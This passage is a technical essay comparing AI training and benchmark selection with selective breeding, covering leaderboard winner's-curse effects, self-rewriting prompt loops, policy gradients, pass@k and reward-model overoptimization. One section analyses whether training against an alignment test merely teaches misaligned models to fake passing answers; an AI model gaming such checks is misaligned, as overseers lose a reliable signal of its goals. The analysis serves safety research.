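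In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the size of the effect. It argued that the simulated gain merely reflected an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. It estimated that a company that tests 50 variants with 3,000 votes gains about 11 points, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in. It also noted that the error margins of the two identical models overlap.

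A rough calculation supports the operators' claim about how much luck raises the top score. With evenly matched opponents, 3,000 votes give a standard error of about 6.3 points, so the best of 50 identical models would be overrated by about 14 points. The error margins in the Aya-Vision-8B test were about 20 points either way, which implies roughly 1,000 votes. Two identical models with that many votes differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. But the best of 27 identical models with 1,000 votes each would be overrated by about 22 points, enough to pass several competitors.

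Real variants also differ in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note defending the leaderboard, objects that the simulation mixes these differences with luck, and argues that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help companies find their best model. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 15 points and each variant receives 1,000 votes. The winner will score about 37 points above the average variant, with about 24 of those points due to quality and 13 to luck. If the winner is scored again using only new votes, its lead will fall to about 24 points.

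That answers the charge of false scores, but not the complaint about unequal access. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues show that a company with 27 attempts can outrank a company that has better models on average but submits only one. LMArena replied that any company may submit as many variants as capacity allows. The AI blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response skipped over companies hiding the scores of the variants they reject.

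The leaderboard's rules have since changed in one respect. In March 2024, LMSYS (2024), which then ran the leaderboard, published a policy that already let companies test unreleased models, receive the results privately and withdraw a model. After the criticism, LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the released model's score would be labeled provisional until the model had collected another 2,000 votes. The site, now called Arena, marks scores from votes collected before a model's release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, under a policy last updated on April 30, 2026. Companies may still test several variants and receive the results privately, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Waiting for new votes reduces the effect of luck on a winning score, but readers still can't see how many variants the company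 tested.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

A leaderboard contest only chooses among existing models, but in Hu and Tang's main experiments each round's winning instruction is also used to generate the next round's variants. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on three tasks. In TREC, the model sorts questions into 50 types. In Banking77, it sorts bank customers' requests into 77 categories. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. Each run began with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In every round, the model was given its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The best version replaced the current one if it scored higher on a small set of selection items, which stayed the same throughout the run. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 *held-out* items that were not used for selection.

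The first rewrite often helped. On TREC, between 75% and 100% of the first round's rewrites improved on the original sentence. In later rounds, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the instruction they came from, and rewriting lowered performance by an average of 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the model and task. With 16 selection items, the winner's real lead over the other rewrites was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead.

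The variation in this loop is much less useful than the variation from mating, which leaves the average breeding value unchanged. A rewritten instruction is usually worse than its parent, so selection must first make up that loss. On TREC, later rewrites by the 7-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average. If the standard deviation is 7.1 points, as in the earlier example, the best of four rewrites, chosen on 16 items, would appear 3.1 points better than the current instruction but actually be 2.0 points worse. With perfect measurement, the best of four would be only about 0.1 points better. The best of 16 would gain 1.7 points with the same short test and 5.3 with a perfect one, so more candidates and better tests both help.

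Hu and Tang then ran a pre-registered study on four combinations of model and task, with eight runs each. When the loop selected on 16 items, its final score was between 13 and 20 points higher than its accuracy on the held-out items. With 256 items, the gap shrank to between 1 and 5 points. The 256-item set also produced better instructions on TREC, where the real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger model. The set's size made no clear difference to the instructions on GSM8K.

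The drop in Banking77 accuracy seen in the exploratory runs did not replicate. Accuracy had fallen by 5.4 points in three runs with 16 items, which suggested that the loop was making the model worse. In the pre-registered runs it fell by 0.6 points, within the margin of error, while the score on the selection items rose by 12.5 points. The selection score therefore gave the appearance of progress when there was almost none, but the evidence that the loop harms the model is weak.

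The formula for the winner's curse was fairly accurate on average. For changes accepted in the first round on 16 items, it predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points after allowing for the acceptance rule, and the observed overstatement was 9.1. It was less accurate for individual settings. On Banking77 the predicted overstatement was 7.0 points and the observed one was 12.9. On TREC with the smaller model, the predicted overstatement was 5.9 points and the observed one was 1.9. Hu and Tang made this comparison after the study, and each of these settings contributed only a few accepted changes.

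A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, still had the problem. It gained 37 to 39 points on TREC, but nearly all of that came from its first rewrite. When Hu and Tang restarted it from a competent instruction, only 5% of its TREC rewrites were improvements. Over eight runs with 16 selection items, the average reported gain was 14.8 points, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. With 256 items, the reported gain was 6.0 points and the held-out gain was 4.6.

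### Reusing the same test

Reusing selection items lets luck accumulate, but it also makes further changes harder. Suppose an instruction has a true accuracy of 60% but, by luck, scores 12 out of 16, or 75%. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 65% will typically score 10 or 11 and be rejected. Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*. It can block better instructions, but since most rewrites are harmful, it can also protect the loop from bad changes.

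Their results fit this explanation but don't prove it. When a rewrite replaced an instruction already selected on the same 16 items, its gain was overstated by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 expected on fresh items. In a separate comparison on TREC, they drew 64 fresh items every round. The loop accepted 33 changes over three runs instead of 16, and ended with a real gain of 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This comparison covered a single exploratory setting, and the runs with fresh items also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from.

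Hu and Tang tried three stricter acceptance rules as a possible remedy. The first required a statistically significant improvement by McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which two instructions produce different results. The second, a Bayesian rule, used the effects of earlier rewrites to estimate how much of a measured gain was real. The third chose the winner on half of the items and required it to win again on the other half.

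None of the alternative rules reliably beat accepting the highest scorer. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points behind in real accuracy and the two-stage rule 1.6 points behind, though neither difference was statistically significant. On TREC, the significance test rejected so many useful early rewrites that it lost 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger.

When Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh items, accepting the highest scorer lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision. The Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better, mainly by accepting fewer changes. It had no such advantage in complete runs, possibly because lock-in already makes the highest-scorer rule accept fewer changes after the first few rounds.

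Measuring a loop's real gain takes fewer evaluations than running the loop. Hu and Tang scored the first and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what 20 rounds with four candidates and 16 items require. The check removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The average real gain in these runs was 6.2 points, so one such check can reveal that a 20-point gain is spurious but can't confirm a real gain of 3 points, which would take a few hundred items.

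### Prompt optimizers and evolving programs

GEPA, a published prompt optimizer, keeps a pool of programs, uses a language model to revise their instructions based on their mistakes, and returns the program with the best validation score. Hu and Tang ran it with Qwen3.5-4B doing the tasks and the larger Qwen3.8-27B writing the revisions. Each run had a budget of 1,000 evaluations. The table compares the gains on the validation items and on the 600 held-out items, in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

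| Task | Reported, 16 items | Real, 16 items | Reported, 256 items | Real, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

The short test, with 16 validation items, greatly exaggerated the gains, yet it led to programs about as good as those from the long test, with 256. A shorter test leaves more of the budget for generating variants. When Hu and Tang extended the TREC and Banking77 runs to 2,250 evaluations, GEPA accumulated 91 programs with the short test and 9 with the long one. The larger pool apparently made up for the less reliable selection. It also made it more likely that some program would score well by luck, and on TREC the overstatement reached 26.5 points.

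MIPROv2, another optimizer, writes all its candidate instructions before it starts choosing among them, so testing on fewer items doesn't increase the variation among them. On TREC, its real gain was 11.4 points with 256 items and 5.8 with 16. On Banking77 with 16 items, it reported a gain of 5 points, but the programs it returned were 1.6 points worse than the original.

Other systems apply the same kind of loop to code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent modifies its own program, and in AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites programs for scientific and algorithmic problems. Rewriting code can produce far more new variants than choosing among checkpoints, but selecting programs on a finite test is still subject to the winner's curse. The Darwin Gödel Machine reduces this risk by testing on progressively larger sets of tasks. Hu and Tang did not test coding agents, so their figures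 may not apply to these systems.

A rising score also doesn't show that evolution was worth the computation it used. The same computation could have gone to more attempts at each task by the original agent, which amounts to best-of-n from a fixed model if a reliable check picks out the successes. Hu and Tang cite a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that evolved agent harnesses, the software that connects a language model to its tools and tasks, did not consistently beat using the same amount of computation on the tasks directly. This raises serious doubt about whether these loops accumulate improvements as breeding does. However, a harness can be reused, which spreads the computation used to evolve it over later tasks, while extra attempts require new computation each time.

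### Averaging randomly altered models

*Evolution strategies* apply selection directly to a model's weights. The developer makes many copies of the model, adds a small random change to every weight in each copy, and scores each copy. The developer then moves the original weights by an average of these changes, in which changes from higher-scoring copies count for more. The next round makes new random changes to the updated weights.

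Averaging matters because a model has so many weights. Suppose that random changes have a standard deviation of σ in every direction, but only movement in one direction affects the score. The best of four copies has moved 1.03σ in the useful direction on average. It has also moved about σ in each of the other directions, which adds up to a random movement of about 31,600σ in a model with a billion weights. If the developer averages the winners from 100 separate groups of four instead of copying one winner, the useful movement is still 1.03σ, but the random movement is only a tenth as long. If the harm from large random movements is proportional to the square of their length, averaging reduces it by a factor of 100.

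Averaging has some of the same benefit as sexual reproduction. An asexual line passes on its harmful mutations along with the useful ones, but the average of many winners mostly keeps what they have in common. The method also avoids the main weakness of instruction rewriting, because small random weight changes help about as often as they hurt. Selection therefore doesn't have to make up for an average loss in each round.

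The developer sets the size of the random changes in every round, so in the ideal case the process matches the earlier fixed-spread example, where ten rounds of best-of-4 gained 10.3 standard deviations. In a real network, the useful direction and its effect on the score change as the weights move. Noisy tests slow the process but don't send it in the wrong direction. If half of the variance in measured scores is luck, the average winner still moves 0.73 standard deviations in the useful direction, and the luck largely cancels over many groups.

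### Selecting on an alignment test or training on it

Developers of AI models also want to know whether a finished model has the goals they intended. An alignment test is a proxy score for this. Developers could reward a model for passing the test during training, or leave the test out of training and discard finished models that fail it. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that only the second use is a good idea.

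In the post's example, 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The developer trains models from randomly chosen ideas until one passes. The odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test, and a pass multiplies them by 9, so the chance that the passing model is aligned is 50%. Since 18% of models pass, the developer has to train between five and six models on average to get one that passes.

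Suppose instead that training penalises failure on the test, and that every misaligned model that fails has a close neighbour in weight space that is also misaligned but passes. Training may then just move a misaligned model to its neighbour, so that every model passes but the chance of alignment stays at 10%. The post illustrates this with someone who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker. They will find one if they ask strangers to translate a sentence without warning, but if they first announce the sentence on a poster, they will attract people who look up the translation.

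The post concedes that the 10% figure is an intuition about where training would lead, while the 50% follows from the assumptions. A commenter objected that training on the test could also change how many models are aligned in the first place. Both effects appear in Bayes' rule:

$$\text{odds of alignment after a pass} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}\times\text{odds before the test}$$

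Suppose 10% of models are aligned, and aligned models pass an alignment test nine times as often as misaligned ones. Keeping only the models that pass raises the aligned share to 50%. If developers instead train on the test until every model passes, the test no longer separates aligned models from misaligned ones, so training is better only if it makes more than 50% of models aligned. If aligned models still pass three times as often after training, and developers keep only those that pass, training needs to raise the share only above 25%. Such an increase is most plausible if developers apply the test early, while the model is too weak to fake its answers and its goals are still forming. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real alignment test, so the calculation clarifies the disagreement between supporters of training and supporters of selection but doesn't settle it.

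Selection also requires enough training runs. A developer who can afford only three has a 45% chance that at least one will produce a model that passes. Selection also helps little if the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned, according to the post's calculation.

The 50% figure also depends on the ideas succeeding or failing independently, as another commenter noted. Suppose that either 20% of the ideas work or none do, with equal probability. The average is still 10%, but a developer who keeps going until a model passes will eventually get a pass in either case. That model has a 69% chance of being aligned if 20% of the ideas work, and is certainly misaligned if none do. The overall chance that it is aligned is therefore about 35%, and a long series of failures before the first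 pass should lower it further.

The advantage of selection shrinks further if developers repair the models that fail instead of discarding them. Suppose they make a small change to a failing model and test it again, up to a total of five attempts. If the changes don't affect its alignment and the test's errors are independent, a misaligned model has a 41% chance of passing at some point, while an aligned one is almost certain to pass. The chance that a passing model is aligned falls from 50% to 21%, even though nobody has trained on the test.

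## Gradient training compared with selection

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model on its own scored outputs, adjusting the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For a model that stores a separate probability for every output, one kind of gradient training is exactly equivalent to selection. The kind developers normally use raises the probability of rare good outputs much more slowly.

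### Update rules for a few outputs

Suppose a model chooses among a few possible outputs. Output i has probability pᵢ and score rᵢ, and its *advantage* Aᵢ is its score minus the average score of the model's outputs. If the outputs were types of organism that grew at rates equal to their scores, the share of each type would change at the rate

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i A_i$$

This is the *replicator equation*, a standard description of selection in evolutionary biology. Dividing both sides by pᵢ shows that an output's relative growth rate equals its advantage, however rare the output is. Over a time t, the equation multiplies each probability by exp(rᵢt) and rescales, which is exponential tilting with β = t.

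A language model doesn't store probabilities directly. It computes a number called a *logit* for each option, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Raising one logit by a small amount ε raises the average score by about εpᵢAᵢ. Ordinary *policy gradient* training changes each logit in proportion to this effect:

$$\frac{d\ell_i}{dt} = p_i A_i$$

The right-hand side is the same as in the replicator equation, but here it changes the logit, which behaves like the logarithm of a probability, so a rare output gets only a small relative increase even if its advantage is large.

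The *natural gradient* removes this handicap. An ordinary gradient step raises the average score as much as possible for a given change in the logits, while a natural gradient step does so for a given KL divergence between the old and new output distributions. For small logit changes, that divergence is half the variance of the changes over the model's outputs, so changing a rare output's logit adds little to it. The best step then changes each logit in proportion to Aᵢ alone, which gives the replicator equation again. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) credits Raab and colleagues with connecting replicator dynamics to natural gradient learning in 2022.

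The table compares the rules for a model with three outputs. The growth rates are relative, so 0.49 means the probability is growing by 49% of its current value per unit of time.

| Output | Score | Probability | Growth rate, selection or natural gradient | Growth rate, policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 50% | −0.51 | −0.25 |
| Middling | 1 | 49% | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Best | 2 | 1% | 1.49 | 0.02 |

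Under the policy gradient, the middling output's probability grows ten times as fast as the best output's, although its advantage is only a third as large.

This early difference has lasting effects. Under selection, the best output overtakes the middling one at t = log 49, or about 3.9. Under the policy gradient, numerical integration shows that the middling output first displaces the bad one, reaching 98% of outputs by t = 30, while the best output's share falls from 1% to about 0.3%. The best output recovers only when the bad one has almost disappeared, and it overtakes the middling one at about t = 400. A higher learning rate would make this happen sooner, but the best output's share would still fall first as long as the steps were small.

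When there are only two outputs and their scores differ by 1, the log-odds of the higher-scoring output rise at a rate of 1 under selection and 2p(1 − p) under the policy gradient, where p is that output's probability. The policy gradient is about 50 times slower when p is 1%, and 500,000 times slower when p is one in a million.

Real language models follow neither rule exactly, because their outputs share weights and developers modify the gradient. Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used variant of the policy gradient, stops raising a text fragment's probability once it has grown by a set ratio. With a limit of 20%, one batch of data can raise a fragment's probability from 60% to about 72%, but only from 1% to about 1.2%.

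### Small steps and variation

The size of a training step also affects how much variation remains. In the running example, refitting a normal distribution to the best-of-4 winners multiplied its standard deviation by 0.70 each round. A small step towards the same winners widens the distribution instead, because their squared distance from the old mean averages 1.55, compared with 1 for the whole population. This average is high because the winners' mean is 1.03 above the old one.

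If a developer replaces only a tenth of the population with winners and refits the normal distribution, the mean rises by 0.10 and the standard deviation goes from 1 to 1.02. A natural gradient step of that size has nearly the same effect. A hundred of these partial refits replace as much of the population as ten full rounds, but they would take the mean to about 37 and the standard deviation to about 9, while ten full refits end at a mean of 3.35 and a standard deviation of 0.03.

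The assumed normal shape produces this runaway growth, because each refit creates a new upper tail above the latest winners. A real model isn't guaranteed to produce such a tail, and most real scores have an upper limit.

### What a gradient adds

Selection keeps some outputs and discards the rest, whereas gradient training can also push the model away from bad outputs. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training models to reason, samples several answers to each prompt. Each answer's weight in the update is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If one of eight answers is correct, it gets a weight of 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If seven are correct, the one wrong answer gets −2.65. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the weights are zero and the prompt has no effect.

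Subtracting the average score doesn't change the average direction of the update. Probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero over many fresh samples, and adding the same constant to every sample's weight doesn't change the average update. For a single question, one small step on only the correct answers therefore moves the model in the same average direction as a step that also uses the wrong ones.

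Subtracting the average score usually reduces noise. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are correct. With the subtraction, every sampled answer, right or wrong, raises the log-odds of being correct by 0.25 times the learning rate. Without it, a correct answer raises them by 0.5 times the learning rate and a wrong answer has no effect. The two methods differ more when training takes repeated steps on the same batch. Fine-tuning on the winners levels off as the model comes to imitate them, while negative weights can keep lowering a bad answer's probability towards zero.

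A gradient gives the direction in which to change each weight. Selection among randomly altered models, as in evolution strategies, can only estimate these directions from the scores of many copies. But fine-tuning on selected outputs is itself gradient descent, so it also gets a direction for every weight. The methods differ in the information that drives the update.

A reward that only marks an answer correct or incorrect contains at most one bit of information. In one experiment by Soubki and colleagues, each update used 128 such rewards to adjust about 4.4 million weights, so the rewards contributed at most 128 bits. The rest of the update came from the model's own answers and its existing weights. A worked solution by a person or a stronger model can contribute far more information, because each fragment is an example of what to write next.

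A neural network that scores images computes a smooth function of the pixels, so a developer can calculate how to change an image to raise its score and train the generator to make that change. The generator can then produce images that score higher than any sampled so far, without any selection among them. This is hard to do directly with text, which is made of discrete tokens, so reinforcement learning on text usually relies on scores for answers the model has already written.

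### Learning only from sampled answers

Like selection, reinforcement learning on sampled answers has no direct information about answers that the model never wrote. In the three-output example, 92% of groups of eight answers don't include the best output. For a model with a separate logit for each output, GRPO changes the logit of output c by

$$\Delta \ell_c = \frac{\eta}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\left[\mathbf{1}\{a_i = c\} - p_c\right]$$

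where G is the number of sampled answers, aᵢ is the i-th of them and Aᵢ is now its weight in the group. The factor in square brackets is 1 − p_c when the sampled answer is c, and −p_c otherwise. The weights in a group add up to zero, so the terms containing p_c cancel, and an output that doesn't appear in the group keeps its logit. In those 92% of groups, the best output stands still while the middling one usually gains.

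The same difficulty arises with hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight attempts contains a correct answer, and the other groups produce no update. Training on other problems may still raise the success rate on this one, because the model uses the same weights for all of them.

### The Price equation for a model update

Soubki and colleagues derive the Price equation for a single training update, treating each prompt-output pair as a member of a population with a score for some trait, such as agreement with the user. A pair's relative fitness, ω, is its probability after the update divided by its probability before. The update doesn't change how flattering a given answer is, so for traits of the text itself the transmission term is zero, and the average score changes by the covariance of ω and the score. For traits measured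 inside the network, the term may not be zero, because training can change how the network represents the same text.

The derivation assumes that every pair with positive probability after the update also had positive probability before it. Otherwise, the average of ω could fall below 1 and the formula would leave out the new outputs. A softmax satisfies this assumption if the sampler allows every fragment. A sampler that discards unlikely fragments can violate it, because an update may lift a fragment above the cut-off. Soubki and colleagues sampled without a cut-off in both of their language-model experiments.

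The first simulation used a model with 512 prompts and 16 possible outputs for each. Only an output's quality affected its reward, but the outputs also had a trait correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. When every probability was known, the equation matched the change exactly, because it is an identity. With 64 or more sampled pairs per update, the estimated total change was within about 0.005 of the true total at the end of training.

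Their hint experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with about half a billion parameters, on arithmetic questions with four options. Most training prompts contained a hint such as "My guess is B." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Hints were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and some runs had no hints. Each run had 100 updates, each using 16 new questions and eight answers per question.

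The test for dependence on hints used 512 questions, each in two versions with different wrong hints. The score was the rate at which the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint named it, minus the rate when the hint named another option. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

Models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Changing the hint had almost no effect on models trained with less accurate hints or no hints. Guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying a hint improves on guessing only if the hint is right more often than that. Averaged over three runs per condition, the change estimated from the covariances was within 0.033 of the measured change.

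Soubki and colleagues also tracked traits inside another model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, while it trained on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. From 32,768 features they picked five that tended to be active in correct answers, five that tended to be active in incorrect ones and five that had almost no correlation with correctness. They measured these features at one layer and trained only later layers, so a given text's feature values never changed and the transmission term was zero. Over 20 updates in each of three runs, the correlation between the estimated and measured changes was 0.98 and the slope was 1.02.

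The Price equation holds by definition, so any mismatch in those figures has to come from sampling error or a mistake in the measurement. The experiment therefore confirms that sampled answers can give a good estimate of the covariance in a real model, but it doesn't test whether the equation is correct.

Calculating ω also requires the weights after the update. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe the equation as accounting for past changes, and say that forecasting would need further assumptions about how the outputs and traits evolve. The breeder's equation relies on one such assumption, that heritability is known. In the feature experiment, a feature's initial correlation with correct answers generally indicated the direction of its change. But the features levelled off after three to five updates, while accuracy on the training problems kept improving.

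The estimate works best over short distances, because it uses outputs sampled before the update. In the running example, a thousand scores from the starting distribution would include nothing near 8.6, the mean after ten generations of mating, so a covariance calculated from those scores would miss most of the change. Adding up estimates between neighbouring checkpoints avoids this problem as long as the checkpoints' outputs overlap.

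### Testing a model against its starting range

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its starting model, usually called the base model, could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems with answers that a program can check. They used *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For each problem, researchers usually estimate the chance of success within k attempts by drawing n answers, where n is at least k, and counting the c correct ones:

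$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

This is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include at least one correct answer.

Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the first attempt. But as the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook the trained ones on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also found that pass@1 rose during training while pass@256 fell.

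A model can improve on average and still solve fewer problems within k attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems with a 2% chance per attempt. After training, the chance is 60% on 70 of them and 1 in 10,000 on the other 30. Training raises pass@1 from 2% to 42% but lowers pass@128 from 92% to 70%. The refitted normal distribution in the running example loses its rare high scores in the same way.

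A model that makes many attempts is also more likely to guess the right number after faulty reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions that reached the correct answer on the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, the base model had one for 5 of 6 clear cases, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Guessing therefore explains few of the base model's successes, though these samples are too small to show which model solves more problems. In the programming tests, guesswork is hardly possible because a program has to pass every unit test.

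Sampling a model a finite number of times, k, tests its sample range but can't establish its support. In the hypothetical example, the trained model appears to have lost 30 problems at k = 128, but it would almost certainly solve all of them with a million attempts. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomically large k, even fragments chosen uniformly at random would eventually form a correct solution. Their argument relies on the base models' success at 128 or 1,024 attempts, which are practical numbers to run.

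The results depend on the sampling settings as well as the model. Yue and colleagues kept only the most likely fragments at each point, up to a combined probability of 95%, so many texts had a probability of exactly zero. They used a temperature of 0.6, which makes unlikely fragments even rarer, and also tried other temperatures.

Five rounds of best-of-4 from a fixed model require 1,024 draws. If a base model solves more problems in 1,024 attempts than its trained version does, five rounds of selection with the same checker would be more accurate than a single answer from the trained model. By this measure, reinforcement learning moved these models less than five rounds of exact reweighting would have. It still saved a lot of sampling, because the trained model needs only one attempt to reach its higher pass@1.

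Proving that a trained model has gone further than selection could is difficult. If a base model fails a problem 1,024 times, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A trained model that solves the problem half of the time may then have improved only about 170-fold, which is within the reach of five rounds of best-of-4, since they can make an answer up to 1,024 times as likely. To rule out ten rounds, the base model's success rate would have to be below about one in two million, and confirming that would take about six million failed attempts. The probability-weighted estimate described earlier for retrained models would need fewer attempts, if the two models' answers overlap enough.

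### Curricula and outside information

Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning abilities of current trained models are bounded by the base model, but their evidence covers only the published training runs they tested, on models with up to 32 billion parameters. One of the programming models had trained for 832 steps. They suggest that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities.

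*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position, that this training can extend a model's reasoning capacity beyond that of the base model. A *curriculum* orders the training tasks so that a model is trained on easier ones first. The paper cites a related method by Amani and colleagues that reveals parts of a worked solution during training.

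Supplying the first steps of a proof can help a model learn to complete the whole proof. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and a model gets each step right 10% of the time. It completes the whole proof about once in 10 billion attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning would almost never find a success. If the developer supplies the first nine steps, the model succeeds 10% of the time, and 57% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one correct answer. Once training has raised its success rate on the last step to 90%, the developer supplies only eight steps, and the model starts out succeeding 9% of the time. Once it gets every step right 90% of the time, it completes the proof on its own 35% of the time.

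The success rate has then risen by a factor of about 3.5 billion, while ten rounds of best-of-4 can raise it by a factor of at most about a million. No single step became more than nine times as likely, but small improvements to the parts multiply into a huge improvement to the whole, as they do when the segments of an output are selected separately. The base model already gave the proof a nonzero probability, but one far too low for the proof to appear in any sample that people could have drawn.

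The worked solution supplies information that a reward for the final answer doesn't contain, so the gain doesn't come from reinforcement learning alone. With a curriculum of easier problems and no worked solutions, what the model learns has to transfer to harder problems through shared weights. Yue and colleagues find that distillation from a stronger model can expand the set of problems a model solves. This also fits the explanation, because the stronger model's answers can contain steps that the weaker model would almost never write.

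### Arguments from evolution and breeding

People most often compare AI training to evolution when arguing about the goals of AI systems. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people use contraception. They argue that AI training may also produce systems whose goals differ from what the training rewarded.

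*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, also compares how much information the two processes can absorb. Natural selection could keep only what fit in a genome of about 750 megabytes, and it added only a few bits per generation. Gradient descent can absorb far more because it calculates how each of billions of weights should change for every batch of text. This contrast applies better to training on human text than to reinforcement learning. Every fragment of a batch of text contains information, while a batch of correct-or-incorrect rewards may contain only a hundred bits or so, however many weights it adjusts.

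Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a genome is too small to hold a complete guide to when lying is safe, so selection sometimes produced people who care about honesty for its own sake. Gradient descent can store huge numbers of conversational patterns, so they expect it to find other ways of producing honest-looking talk. They add that natural selection can sometimes find deeper solutions, because it can change how an organism develops, whereas gradient descent adjusts weights within a fixed design. If Anyone Builds It recommends using narrow biological analogies with care and warns against broad ones.

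Critics of the evolution analogy say selective breeding is a better comparison, because a developer chooses the training data and rewards much as a breeder chooses which animals reproduce and in what surroundings. Some critics find this precedent mildly hopeful, since companion dogs seldom attack people unprompted. They also argue that gradient descent can shape behaviour more precisely than breeding, and that a network, unlike a genome, can represent a complex idea such as human welfare.

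Supporters of the analogy reply that breeders control only the traits they check. People bred pugs and bulldogs for their looks and got dogs with breathing problems. Another reply is that the book uses evolution to support a limited claim, that the link between what a training run rewards and the goals of the resulting system is complicated. The conclusion that alignment is beyond current methods needs further premises, such as that some problems stay hidden until a system has many more options. On this reading, developers' advantages over evolution, such as being able to test and correct a model, are relevant to those further premises but don't undermine the limited claim. A critic can fairly object that few readers would take the book's argument to be so narrow.

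*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* criticises a different use of the analogy. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to many new tasks while its alignment fails to keep up. According to the essay, people learn far faster than their genes change. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while the genome goes through one round of selection. Culture then passes part of what people learn to the next generation, which in the terms of the Price equation is a second, much faster route of transmission.

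Several of these claims bear on how far training can move a distribution, including those about the amount of information in each update, the direction a gradient gives for every weight, and the speed of learning within a lifetime. Whether the analogy is to natural selection or breeding doesn't affect that distance, because the Price equation is the same for both.

The arguments about contraception, honesty and companion dogs concern goals, and they depend on how a trained system behaves in situations its training didn't cover. The Illinois experiment and pass@k can't settle them, because maize has no goals and two models with different goals could solve exactly the same set of problems.

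## What happens to the target and to traits nobody scored

In the tests by Yue and colleagues, a program could check most answers, so the proxy score nearly matched the target. Most proxy scores are less accurate. A *reward model*, a network that learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer, sometimes gives a poor answer a high score, and repeated selection keeps these poor answers along with the good ones. Selection also changes traits that the score never measured, as poultry breeders found.

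### Noise wastes part of the gain

Suppose the proxy score in the running example is the sum of the target and an independent error, and each follows a normal distribution with a variance of one half. The proxy score still starts as a standard normal distribution. Its correlation with the target is √0.5, or 0.71. The calculation that gave average breeding values earlier now gives the average target value at a proxy score of P:

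$$\bar{T}(P) = \mu_T + \frac{V_T}{V_T + V_E}\,(P - \mu_P)$$

Here V_T is the variance of the target, V_E is the variance of the error, and μ_T and μ_P are the starting means. The fraction equals one half, so the target mean rises half as much as the proxy mean, however strong the selection. One round of best-of-4 raises the proxy mean by 1.03 and the target mean by 0.51. Ten rounds from a fixed model raise them by 4.87 and 2.43. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that the formula also holds approximately for other kinds of error, if the error is small and bounded and the target is normal.

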